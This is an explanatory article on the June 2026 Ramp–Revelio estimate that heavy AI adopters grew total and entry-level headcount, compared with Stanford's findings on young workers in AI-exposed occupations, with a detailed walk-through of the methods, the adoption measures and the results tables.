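# The Ramp–Revelio finding on AI adoption and entry-level jobs, and the "jobs boom" debate of September 2026

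## The two findings and the terms needed to compare them

The Ramp–Revelio finding is an estimate of how employment changes at American companies after they begin paying for generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. Economists at two companies, Ramp and Revelio Labs, published it on 30 June 2026. They reported that employment grew, including in junior jobs. Ten months earlier, however, economists at Stanford University had published widely reported evidence that employment of young workers was falling behind in the occupations where AI can do most of the work. Both results have since been cited in the debate over whether AI destroys jobs or creates them.

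In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) compared US firms in the top third of AI adopters by spending per employee with similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. They estimated that, on average over the two years after adoption, the adopters had 10% more employees and 12% more entry-level employees than they would have had if they had grown like the other firms.

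*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% between late 2022 and July 2025, relative to employment of the same age group in the least exposed occupations. The estimate adjusts for changes that affected each employer as a whole.

One study compared firms with other firms, and the other compared occupations with other occupations, so their findings do not necessarily contradict each other. They appear to conflict because both concern junior workers in the United States in the years after ChatGPT. If AI replaces junior workers, the firms that buy the most AI per head should be the first to employ fewer of them, yet junior employment at those firms rose. Kharazian and colleagues concluded that their estimates counter the view that intensive adoption is already reducing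 junior employment at adopting firms.

### The order of publication

The Stanford paper came out on 26 August 2025. *First-of-its-kind Stanford study* (Lichtenberg, 2025), published in Fortune that morning, described the 13% as a relative decline, as the paper had. *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study* (Mousicos, 2025), published the same day on the technology site Tech.co, said that entry-level employment had dropped 13% as a result of AI. This is a stronger claim because it presents a gap between groups as a loss of jobs and attributes that loss to AI.

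On 13 November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised the estimate to 16% using two more months of data, and closed by asking for better information on which firms use AI. The Ramp–Revelio paper of 30 June 2026 was an attempt to supply that information. Kharazian (2026) announced it the same day in Ramp's economics newsletter, under the title *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, and added in the subtitle that there were "no promises on your specific job".

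The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen revised their work again on 12 August 2026. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) puts the shortfall at 19% and describes its results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". The 19% does not continue the earlier series, which runs from 13% to 16%, because it uses a simpler measure that does not adjust for each employer. By that measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

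The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* followed on 4 September 2026, the day of a strong official jobs report. The word "postponed" refers to a cover leader of 14 May, The Economist's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The September article gives its own estimate that AI has created around one million American jobs, and does not use the Ramp–Revelio study. The June headline "AI isn't killing jobs" is therefore about firms that buy AI and rests on different evidence from "An AI jobs boom is here", which is about the national economy.

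The two findings became linked on 7 September, Labor Day, when the economist Noah Smith cited both in a post in his newsletter, Noahpinion, arguing that AI keeps failing to kill jobs. That evening, Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) summarised Smith's post alongside The Economist's estimate.

### The companies behind the data

Ramp sells businesses corporate cards and software for paying bills and managing spending. Because it processes its customers' payments, it has a record of when a customer starts paying an AI vendor, which vendor, and how much. Revelio Labs sells workforce data. It assembles public online professional profiles, like those on LinkedIn, into job histories, and uses these to estimate how many people a company employs each month and in what roles. Kharazian and Stevens work at Ramp, and Simon is Revelio's chief economist. The three joined the two companies'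 records for 21,559 firms.

Both companies benefit from attention to the result because it advertises their data. That is a reason to examine the method carefully, but hardly a reason to dismiss it. The Stanford authors also depended on a company, since their records came from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, which gave them access.

### What each study counts

Kharazian and colleagues measure headcount, the number of people a firm employs at a given time. Headcount is a stock, so it can rise without any extra hiring if fewer people leave. For example, a firm of 50 people that normally hires ten and loses ten each year would grow to 55, a rise of 10%, if it still hired ten but lost only five. The June announcement on Ramp's website, *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), ran under the heading "Companies hire more after AI adoption", but a rise in headcount alone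 can't show that hiring increased.

The studies also define junior workers differently. In the Ramp–Revelio study, "entry-level" means a job in the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority grades, regardless of the worker's age. The Stanford study defines early-career workers as those aged 22 to 25, regardless of grade. The entry-level group can therefore include a 45-year-old who takes a basic clerical job, while the early-career group can include a 24-year-old who runs a team.

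| | Ramp–Revelio, June 2026 | Stanford, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Firms that spend heavily on AI, and similar firms yet to adopt | Occupations most and least exposed to AI |
| Evidence of AI | The firm's payments to AI vendors | A score for the occupation |
| Junior workers | Lowest two of seven seniority grades | Ages 22 to 25 |
| Starting point | The month in which each firm adopts | October 2022, just before ChatGPT |
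| Result for junior workers | 12% higher | 13% lower |

A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it pays AI vendors at least $100 a month. Heavy adopters are the top third of these firms by AI spending per employee in their first three months, and light adopters are the rest. The 10% and 12% figures apply only to heavy adopters. Kharazian and colleagues found no detectable change among light adopters.

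The Stanford 13% is a relative decline, so it does not by itself show whether the number of jobs fell. Suppose employment in the least exposed occupations grows from 100 to 115 while employment in the most exposed stays at 100. The most exposed group has lost no jobs, but its employment is 13% lower than if it had kept pace (100 divided by 115 is 0.87). If the least exposed group had instead grown to 108 and the most exposed had shrunk to 94, the relative decline would also be 13%, but the most exposed group would have lost 6% of its jobs.

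### How to read the estimates

Behind both results is the logic of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated one. Say that a group of firms adopts AI and goes from 100 employees to 112, while firms without AI go from 100 to 105 over the same months. The estimated effect is

(112 − 100) − (105 − 100) = 7,

or seven extra employees per hundred. The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups alike, such as a good year for the economy.

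The remaining difference of seven employees is the effect of AI only if the adopters would also have added five without it. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can test it directly, because nobody can observe how the same firms would have grown without adopting AI, but their growth before adoption offers some guidance. For example, if the comparison firms grew from 95 to 100 employees in the year before adoption and the future adopters grew from 90 to 100, the adopters were already gaining five more employees a year than the others. In that case, five of the seven may have nothing to do with AI.

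Firms that adopt AI tend to have been growing faster beforehand than firms that never do. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compare adopters mainly with not-yet adopters, which are firms that adopt later and serve as the comparison group until then. A company that bought AI in 2024 probably had growth prospects more like those of a company that buys it in 2025 than those of one that never does. Judging how well this solves the problem requires the evidence on causation.

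An event study repeats the calculation for each month and plots the results, with the month before adoption set to zero. Because firms adopt at different dates, the horizontal axis shows months since adoption. A firm that adopted in March 2024 reaches month 6 in September 2024, and one that adopted in January 2025 reaches it in July 2025. The Ramp–Revelio plots run from 12 months before adoption to 24 months after. A hypothetical plot might show gaps of 0% at months −12 and −6, then 3% at month 6, 6% at month 12 and 12% at month 24. The flat line before adoption is what we would expect to see if trends were parallel. If the line had climbed from −6% to zero before adoption, the rise afterwards might be a continuation of that earlier trend.

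In the same invented plot, the effect climbs steadily from zero to 12% over 24 months and averages 6% over the period. Both numbers describe it correctly, so a headline percentage could mean either one. The Ramp–Revelio 10% is an average across the months after adoption, although Kharazian's statement that heavy adopters "grow headcount 10%" over two years could easily be read as the gap at the end of that period.

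The Stanford event study uses October 2022 as the starting point for everyone and compares the employment of young workers in more exposed occupations with that of young workers in the least exposed. It has no adoption date because the payroll records do not show which employers use AI.

Both teams report their estimates in log points, which are differences in the natural logarithm of employment, usually multiplied by 100. Log points are convenient because successive changes can be added. An estimate *x*, written as a decimal, converts to a percentage change of 100 × (eˣ − 1). The Ramp–Revelio estimate for total headcount is 0.097, or 9.7 log points, which converts to 10.2%, and the entry-level estimate of 0.113 converts to 12.0%. The two scales nearly agree for small changes but diverge for large ones, so a rise of 50 log points is a rise of 65%.

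The conversion also depends on the sign. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a decline of 12 log points in the body of their August 2025 paper and 15 in the November revision. By the formula, these are falls of 11.3% and 13.9%. The 13% and 16% in the abstracts are what the formula gives for *rises* of 12 and 15 log points, so the team seems to have converted the size of the gap without its minus sign. If so, 13% is how far the least exposed group had pulled ahead of the most exposed one. The discrepancy is too small to change the argument, and 13% is the commonly cited figure.

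### Exposure is not adoption

Researchers give each occupation an AI exposure score by judging whether AI could do or greatly speed up each of its tasks, then combining the answers. In a simplified version with ten equally important tasks per occupation, a bookkeeper with seven tasks that a language model could do or greatly speed up scores 0.7, and a roofer with one scores 0.1. The main scores in the Stanford study come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to rate the tasks in O*NET, a US government-sponsored database of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by these scores and divided them into five groups, or quintiles. As a check, they used a second measure, based on the share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that concern each occupation's tasks.

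Every bookkeeper in the country gets the same exposure score of 0.7, whether or not their employer pays for AI. AI may also be capable of many more tasks than it is used for. Kharazian and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which AI could in theory perform 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but only 33% showed meaningful use. Payment records avoid this problem but miss firms whose staff use only free or personal accounts.

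### Why theory does not settle the question

Economic theory doesn't firmly predict whether automation will raise or lower employment. In a 2019 paper that Noahpinion quotes at length, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate three effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over tasks that workers used to do. Through the productivity effect, cheaper production can expand output and so raise demand for workers in the tasks that remain. The reinstatement effect occurs when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as web design, which the internet created.

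Suppose ten people at an accounting firm prepare 1,000 tax returns a year, and AI cuts the labour in each return by a fifth. Eight people can now do the same work. If the firm lowers its prices and attracts 1,250 returns, it needs all ten again, and with 1,500 returns it needs twelve. If someone also has to check the software's output, that adds another job. The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in their paper. The extra jobs don't have to go to the kind of worker whose tasks disappeared. The firm might end up with twelve people but fewer trainees, or with more trainees because each of them can now handle harder returns.

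The rule of thumb for earlier waves of automation was that machines replaced routine work and complemented the rest. Kharazian and colleagues point out that generative AI breaks this rule because it does non-routine tasks such as drafting, coding and summarising, and they call the theoretical prediction ambiguous.

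## How the Ramp–Revelio study measured AI adoption and employment

Theory does not settle how AI adoption affects employment, so answering the question requires data on which firms adopted AI, when, and how many people they employed before and after. Because no standard economic dataset contains all of this, Kharazian and colleagues built one from Ramp's payment records and Revelio's job histories.

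### AI spending from cards and invoices

Ramp's bill-payment records matter even more than its card records because most of the spending in its data isn't on cards. Stevens (2026) reported in *Payrolls to Prompts* that bank transfers, the usual way to pay an invoice, account for 66% of it.

Kharazian and colleagues identify AI spending from merchant names and from the individual lines of receipts and invoices, which Ramp often has. They count spending on language models, coding agents (programs that write and edit software with little supervision), image and video generators, and AI search tools. They also count two services that mainly technical firms buy: rented time on the chips that run AI models, and access to a model from the firm's own software, which vendors bill by the token (a fragment of text).

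The definition therefore includes firms that sell AI products as well as firms that use AI in their work. A start-up that sells a chatbot pays for model access each time a customer asks a question, so its AI bill grows with its sales. The spending measure counts that bill the same way as an accounting firm's chat subscriptions.

### Headcount from online profiles

Revelio calculates headcounts by adding up millions of public profiles. If a profile shows that someone sold software for a company from March 2023 to May 2025, Revelio can count one salesperson there in each of those months.

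Some kinds of workers are much more likely than others to keep a profile, so Revelio weights the profiles to correct for this. If only half the people in an occupation had profiles, for example, each profile would count as two workers. Kharazian and colleagues cite earlier checks in which the weighted counts closely tracked labour-market benchmarks, but the only benchmark they name is Revelio's own public statistics. People also update their profiles late, which makes the most recent months unreliable, so the study's data end in February 2026, four months before publication.

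The entry-level group, Revelio's lowest two seniority grades, is broad. It holds about half the staff at firms that never adopt AI.

### Joining the records and choosing the firms

The Ramp–Revelio study treated a Ramp customer and a Revelio company as the same firm if they had exactly the same web domain. Where several Revelio companies shared a domain, as a parent and its subsidiaries might, the study chose one by its name and size. It then removed duplicates so that each Ramp customer matched at most one Revelio company, and vice versa.

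A firm qualifies for the study once it has spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp, on anything, for six months in a row. After that, the study includes only months in which the firm spends at least $5,000 through Ramp and has at least five employees by Revelio's weighted count. The spending minimum presumably excludes firms that make most of their payments through another provider, because Ramp would not see AI purchases made that way.

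Adopters must also have started paying for AI at least three months after they qualified, so that the data include a period before adoption, and the data must cover their first three months of AI spending. The final sample has 21,559 firms, with monthly data between January 2021 and February 2026.

### The adoption rule and the intensity formula

Written as a formula, a firm's adoption month *G* is the earliest month *t* that satisfies

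AI(*t*) ≥ $100, AI(*t* + 1) ≥ $100 and AI(*t* + 2) ≥ $100,

where AI(*t*) is the firm's AI spending in month *t*. The three-month requirement screens out an employee's one-off experiment. Once a firm has adopted, it remains an adopter even if it later cancels everything.

Intensity is average monthly AI spending per employee over the first three months:

intensity = [AI(*G*) + AI(*G* + 1) + AI(*G* + 2)] ÷ [3 × headcount(*G* − 1)].

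A hypothetical design agency with 20 employees pays AI vendors $150 in January 2024, nothing in February, $90 in March, $400 in April, $600 in May and $800 in June. Its adoption month is April, because it did not keep paying after January and spent less than $100 in March. It spends $1,800 in the first three months of adoption and has 20 employees in March, so its intensity is 1,800 ÷ (3 × 20), or $30 per employee per month. This is close to the average for heavy adopters. An agency of 200 people with the same bills would score $3, close to the average for light adopters.

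Because of the $100 minimum, a firm with five employees must spend at least $20 per employee to count as an adopter, while a firm with 200 can qualify at 50 cents. Very small firms can therefore hardly be light adopters, which is part of the reason heavy adopters turn out to be small.

Kharazian and colleagues tried other measures of intensity, including total AI spending, its share of all spending and the number of vendors. They preferred spending per head partly because it tracked purchases of more advanced products. In Ramp's letter announcing the study, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian describes heavy adopters as firms that buy several models, coding agents and direct model access rather than simple chat subscriptions.

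A growing firm tends to buy more of everything, so a measure based on later spending could label firms as heavy adopters *because* they had grown. Using the first three months of spending and the headcount from before adoption limits that problem. In the study, early spending also closely predicted spending two years later.

### Which firms adopt, and which adopt heavily

The table below describes adopters in the month before they adopted and never-adopters in December 2024.

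| | Never-adopters | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Mean headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Mean entry-level headcount | 66 | 100 | 10 |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Mean salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| Mean AI spending per employee per month | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |

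Adopters have a mean of 144 employees, compared with 104 for never-adopters. Light adopters average nearly twice as many employees as never-adopters, while heavy adopters average about a quarter as many. A minority of big companies pulls the never-adopters' mean well above their median of 27.

The headline estimates come from heavy adopters, which make up only 8% of the firms in the sample. These firms employ an estimated 44,000 of the sample's roughly 2.5 million workers, or just under 2%, based on multiplying the number of firms in each group by its mean headcount.

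Heavy adoption in this study did not require much spending. At the average rates in the table, a heavy adopter with 27 staff would pay about $900 a month, and a light adopter with 193 staff would pay about $540. Spending has since risen sharply among the top spenders. In September 2026, according to Ramp's monthly AI Index, the median firm paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee, and the top tenth of payers spent a median of $813. What a heavy adopter spent in the study might therefore look ordinary today.

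Adopters differ from other firms even more clearly in funding than in size. Venture capital backs 34% of adopters and 9.5% of never-adopters. Kharazian argues in the June letter that who funds a firm predicts its AI use better than its sector does, and that AI spreads through networks of investors and former colleagues. Kharazian supports this by pointing out that technology companies in California are more likely to use AI than similar ones in New York.

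AI adoption still varied by sector. By December 2025, 54% of the sample's information firms (which include software, internet and media companies) had adopted AI, compared with 44% in finance and insurance and 36% in professional, scientific and technical services. The rate was 23% in manufacturing, 15% in construction, 14% in health care and about 11% in hotels and restaurants. Adoption also rose with size, from under 15% of firms with fewer than ten people to roughly 40% of those with 250 or more. Firms with some engineers adopted AI more often than firms with none, but the rate peaked where engineers made up between 30% and 50% of staff. The authors guess that these firms have enough technical skill to set up AI and enough other work to try it on.

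### The comparison with later adopters

Heavy adopters' earlier growth was 8.9%, compared with 1.6% for never-adopters, which is why Kharazian and colleagues prefer not-yet adopters as the comparison group. Light and heavy adopters also differ in size, sector and growth, so the study compares heavy adopters only with firms that will later become heavy adopters, and light adopters only with future light adopters.

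Firms adopt AI at different times, which creates a further difficulty. The conventional method, a two-way fixed effects regression, gives every firm and every month its own baseline and estimates a single effect of adoption. It uses some firms that have already adopted as a comparison for firms that adopt later. If employment keeps rising for two years because of AI, a firm in its second year is still growing, and the regression subtracts that growth from the effect it finds for newer adopters. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, warn that the resulting figure is a weighted sum of many different effects, and that some of the weights can be negative.

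Their alternative is to estimate a separate effect for every cohort (the firms that adopt in the same month) in every later month. In the Ramp–Revelio version, the effect for the cohort that adopts in month *g*, measured in month *t*, is

ATTₖ(*g*, *t*) = E[*Y*ₜ(*g*) − *Y*ₜ(0) | *G* = *g*, group *k*].

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", and E means the average across firms. *Y*ₜ(*g*) is the logarithm of a firm's headcount in month *t* after adopting in month *g*, *Y*ₜ(0) is what that logarithm would have been without adoption, and *k* is the light or heavy group.

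The estimator fills in *Y*ₜ(0), which nobody can observe, using the growth of not-yet adopters:

estimate = (average change in *Y* from month *g* − 1 to month *t* in the cohort) − (average change over the same months among firms in the same group that adopt after month *t*).

For example, the September 2024 estimate for heavy adopters that started in March compares their average change in log headcount since February, the last month before adoption, with the average change over the same period among future heavy adopters that had not started by the end of September. If log headcount rose by 0.08 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, the estimated effect is 0.03, or about 3%. A firm that adopts in October 2024 is in the comparison group for September but not for October.

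The study also adjusts for sector. In the method's original form, this means giving more weight to comparison firms that resemble the adopters, so that a group of mostly software companies is compared mostly with other software companies. The study then averages the separate effects by number of months since adoption to produce the event-study plots, and across all the months after adoption, up to the 24th, to produce the headline figures.

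Because the outcome is a logarithm, the estimates describe the typical firm's proportional growth rather than the total number of jobs added. A company that grows from 10 people to 11 counts as much as one that grows from 1,000 to 1,100. For entry-level jobs and other subgroups, the study uses the logarithm of one plus the headcount, since some firms have nobody in a category and zero has no logarithm. This slightly changes what the percentages mean in small firms. In a firm with ten entry-level workers, a measured rise of 12% corresponds to about 1.3 extra workers rather than 1.2.

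Using later adopters makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer firms to compare. The methods survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) describes a version in which the not-yet-treated pool includes units that never receive the treatment, which makes it larger and can make the estimates more precise. Kharazian and colleagues leave out firms that never adopt, so their comparison group for heavy adopters starts with fewer than 1,664 firms and shrinks each month as more of them adopt.

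The study uses three months of spending to classify a firm as an adopter, and its data end in February 2026, so the last firms it can classify adopted in December 2025. After November 2025, no not-yet adopters remain for comparison, so only firms that adopted by November 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release, can contribute to the estimate for month 24.

### What payments reveal and what they miss

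Payment records can distinguish between two law firms with identical staff when only one buys AI, which exposure scores cannot do. They also show when a firm bought AI and how much it spent, so researchers can compare the firm with its own past.

Payments are a less complete guide to *use*, because some AI comes bundled with other software at no separate charge. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian warned that the company was probably undercounting businesses that use Google's Gemini for free through Google Workspace plans. Stevens left Google, Meta and Microsoft out of the earlier study because it was hard to isolate what customers spent on their AI products. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* has similar gaps because it covers only paid services, leaving out free tools, custom-built systems and AI features inside other applications.

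Workers can also start using AI before their employer does. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of US firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. The two groups only partly overlap, because some firms had adopted AI without their workers using it for tasks.

In the Ramp–Revelio comparison, some not-yet adopters were therefore probably using AI already, and some adopters began earlier than their payments suggest. If AI raises or lowers employment, these errors would tend to shrink the measured difference between the two groups, but would not normally turn a fall in jobs into a rise.

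A payment also does not show who uses the product, or whether anyone does. Spending of $30 per employee could pay for a subscription for everyone at the firm or an expensive coding agent for two engineers.

### How many firms use AI

Of the 21,559 firms in the sample, 5,633 (26%) had adopted AI under the three-month rule. All of the firms use Ramp, so this share is not an estimate for American business as a whole. Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that its customers may be more likely than others to adopt AI.

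The official estimate is lower. Between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, citing a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the figure at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Older Census figures are not comparable with these because, until November 2025, the survey asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which many respondents took to exclude office work. The new question covers any business function.

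Surveys of executives give far higher adoption rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of US firms were using AI in November 2025, and 69% across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The US figure weights each firm by its employment, so it is closer to the share of workers whose employer uses AI, which can be very different from the share of firms that use it. For example, if nine firms with ten employees each do not use AI and one firm with 910 employees does, 10% of firms use AI but 91% of workers are at a firm that does.

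| Source | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp–Revelio sample | At least $100 a month for three months running | 26% of firms |
| Ramp AI Index, December 2025 | Any AI payment in the month | 47% of firms |
| Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% of firms |
| Bonney and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Use in a business function | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
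| Yotzov and colleagues, US, November 2025 | Any of several technologies, including robotics | 78%, weighted by employment |

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) writes that the surveys probably differ mainly because some count firms and others count workers. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half the workforce and adopt AI most often. But Census Bureau data suggest that this explains only part of the gap. Weighting by employment raises the rate that Bonney and colleagues found from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%.

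Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each survey counts as AI. Yotzov and colleagues asked about a list of technologies that included machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. When Allen restricts the same US survey to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, the employment-weighted rate drops to 54%. Allen adds that senior managers may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

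Kharazian and colleagues also track the share of all active firms in their data that have passed the $100 threshold. They judge this share to be closer to the executive survey results than to the Census rate. The 26% figure is probably lower because the final sample excludes firms that adopted AI too early to have a usable record from before adoption.

The sources agree more closely on which sectors use AI most. In the Census survey of May 2026, the rate of AI use was 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. The Ramp–Revelio rates for December 2025 are higher, at 54%, 44% and 22%, but the three sectors rank in the same order.

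## What the Ramp–Revelio study found

Kharazian and colleagues used adoption dates and monthly headcounts for the same firms to estimate how employment changed after a firm began paying for AI. Total and entry-level employment grew faster at heavy adopters than at similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. Light adopters, which employ far more people, showed no detectable change.

### The main estimates

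Kharazian and colleagues publish each estimate with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, the estimate is not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could account for it. The table shows the published estimates in log points, written as decimals, and the percentages and intervals calculated from them.

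| | Heavy adopters: estimate (standard error) | Heavy adopters: change (95% interval) | Light adopters: estimate (standard error) | Light adopters: change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | 0.097 (0.022) | 10.2% (5.5 to 15.0) | −0.006 (0.016) | −0.6% (−3.7 to 2.6) |
| Entry-level | 0.113 (0.030) | 12.0% (5.6 to 18.7) | −0.017 (0.018) | −1.7% (−5.1 to 1.8) |
| Above entry level | 0.074 (0.023) | 7.7% (2.9 to 12.6) | 0.004 (0.016) | 0.4% (−2.7 to 3.6) |
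| Managers and above | 0.065 (0.020) | 6.7% (2.6 to 11.0) | 0.010 (0.015) | 1.0% (−1.9 to 4.0) |

All four estimates for heavy adopters are clearly above zero, but their sizes are uncertain. The data fit a 5.5% rise in total headcount almost as well as a 15% rise. The intervals for entry-level and more senior jobs overlap too much to tell from this table which grew faster.

None of the estimates for light adopters is distinguishable from zero. But the confidence intervals include a 4% fall in total headcount and a 5% fall in entry-level jobs, so the results don't show that light adoption had no effect.

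The 12% is also a less exact percentage than the 10.2%, because the study adds one to each entry-level headcount before taking the logarithm. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, argue that researchers should not read estimates of this kind as percentages. A rise from zero workers to one has no defined percentage change, but the formula treats it the same as a rise from nine to 19, because both headcounts double once the extra one is added. The problem is probably worse for narrow occupations than for entry-level jobs as a whole, because many small firms have no workers in those occupations.

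### The average and the monthly path

The 10.2% is an average over months 0 to 24, and the monthly estimates behind it start near zero and end far above it.

| Months since adoption | Estimate for heavy adopters | Change in total headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4% |
| 12 | 0.188 | 21% |
| 18 | 0.277 | 32% |
| 24 | 0.452 | 57% |

If every month counted equally, the average would be about 0.19, twice the published 0.097. Kharazian and colleagues instead report the "simple" average, which weights each cohort's effect in each month by the number of firms in the cohort. R Documentation's *Aggregate Group-Time Average Treatment Effects*, a manual page for software that applies this method, describes these as "weights proportional to group size". Firms that adopted in 2025 contribute early months but no late ones, so the early months, when the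 effects are small, carry more weight. If the weight fell steadily from month 0 to nothing at month 24, the estimates in the table would average about 0.11, close to the published figure.

The late estimates are the least reliable, so the 57% gain is much less certain than the 7% gain at month 6. Kharazian and colleagues caution that the late estimates rely on fewer firms and have wider intervals. The comparison group is also smaller by then, because it shrinks as more firms adopt AI.

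The mix of firms also changes along the curve. In an invented example, firms that adopted in 2023 gain 20% by month 6 and then stop growing, while an equal number that adopted in early 2025 gain nothing. The average effect is 10% at month 6. By month 24, only the 2023 adopters have any data, so the average is 20%, even though no firm has grown since month 6. Callaway and Sant'Anna show that a changing mix can make the average effect appear to rise even when the effect is falling in every cohort. They suggest following the same firms throughout and leaving out those with too few months of data. Kharazian and colleagues do not report such a version, so the curve may climb partly because the earliest adopters gained the most.

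### Entry-level workers as a share of staff

Kharazian and colleagues also estimated changes in each group's share of a firm's staff, to see whether junior jobs grew faster than others. At heavy adopters, the entry-level share rose by 1.15 percentage points relative to firms that had not yet adopted AI (95% interval 0.01 to 2.28). At light adopters, it fell by 0.52 points (95% interval −1.03 to −0.01). Both results are only just statistically significant at the 5% level.

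The share of managers and above moved the other way, falling by 1.52 points at heavy adopters and rising by 0.66 points at light adopters. Light adopters thus shifted slightly from junior to senior staff, as we would expect if AI were taking over some junior work. Kharazian's announcement reports the rise in the entry-level share at heavy adopters but leaves out the fall at light adopters.

Both shifts are small. A change of 1.15 percentage points is about a third of one job at the average heavy adopter, which has 27 employees, and 0.52 points is about one job at the average light adopter, which has 193. The falling share at light adopters does not prove that they cut entry-level jobs, since their entry-level headcount did not change detectably.

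The share estimates are also averages over the two years after adoption, but Kharazian's letter on Ramp's website presents the 1.15 points as the increase at the end of the period.

### Results by role and sector

Employment at heavy adopters grew across most kinds of work. Kharazian and colleagues estimate that headcount rose by 10.3% in sales, 7.8% in administration, 7.3% in engineering, 6.3% in customer service and 5.6% among scientists, all statistically significant increases. The estimates for marketing (5.7%) and finance (4.6%) narrowly miss significance at the 5% level. Operations, at about 2%, was the only category without a clear sign of growth.

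Entry-level engineering is a useful case because AI coding tools can do much of what junior programmers do. Headcount in these jobs rose by 6.3% at heavy adopters, with an interval of 1% to 12%. Entry-level engineers' share of all staff barely changed, because the firms also grew overall.

Kharazian and colleagues found no strong relationship between how exposed a role seems to AI and how its headcount changed. But the estimates are too imprecise to rank the roles with confidence. The interval for engineering, for example, runs from about 1% to 14%, which includes the estimates for every other role.

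By sector, only one result for heavy adopters is significant: a 13.4% rise in Information, the sector that includes software companies.

| Sector group | Change in total headcount at heavy adopters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 13.4% | 1.2% to 27.1% |
| Professional and technical services | 7.1% | −2.7% to 17.9% |
| Finance and insurance | −3.0% | −17.0% to 13.5% |
| Industry, trade, logistics and resources | −0.5% | −8.7% to 8.5% |
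| Health, education and public services | 5.3% | −20.6% to 39.7% |
| Consumer, administrative, real estate and other services | −1.2% | −8.8% to 7.1% |

Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the gains are concentrated in Information. The table shows only that Information is the one sector where the study can detect gains. Dividing 1,664 firms among six groups leaves few in each, and the interval for health and education is wide enough to include a large gain or a large loss. The gap between Information and professional services could easily be due to chance. Even the gap between Information and the group of consumer and other services, which the study measures most precisely, is not quite significant at the 5% level.

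No sector shows a significant change among light adopters. In Information, where heavy adopters gained most, the estimated change for light adopters is −2.8%, with an interval from −11% to 6%.

### The comparison with never-adopters

Most of the estimates are higher when adopters are compared with firms that never adopted AI. In that comparison, heavy adopters gained about 12.5% in total headcount, though their entry-level gain was slightly lower, at 11.5%. Light adopters gained 6.5% in total headcount and 4.4% in entry-level jobs.

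The choice of comparison group makes only a small difference for heavy adopters, but it determines whether light adopters show any gain at all. When AI buyers are compared with all other firms, spending even a few dollars per employee is associated with faster job growth. That association disappears when light adopters are compared with firms that would soon make similar purchases. Kharazian and colleagues give little weight to the comparison with never-adopters because adopters were already growing faster before they bought AI.

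### The effect in numbers of people

Heavy adopters are small firms, so large percentage gains amount to few jobs at each one. At the average heavy adopter, which has 27 employees, a 10.2% gain is just under three people. That firm starts with about ten entry-level workers, so a 12% gain in entry-level jobs is a little more than one person.

Multiplying the number of firms by their average headcount before adoption gives about 44,000 employees at heavy adopters and 768,000 at light adopters, or 812,000 altogether. The table below applies the estimated percentages to those numbers to give a rough sense of the totals.

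| | Employees before adoption | Implied change in jobs | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy adopters, all jobs | 44,000 | +4,500 | +2,500 to +6,700 |
| Light adopters, all jobs | 768,000 | −4,600 | −28,000 to +20,000 |
| Heavy adopters, entry-level | 16,000 | +2,000 | +900 to +3,100 |
| Light adopters, entry-level | 397,000 | −6,700 | −20,000 to +7,000 |

These figures are not estimates from the study. It counts every firm equally regardless of size, so the actual percentage change in total jobs could differ.

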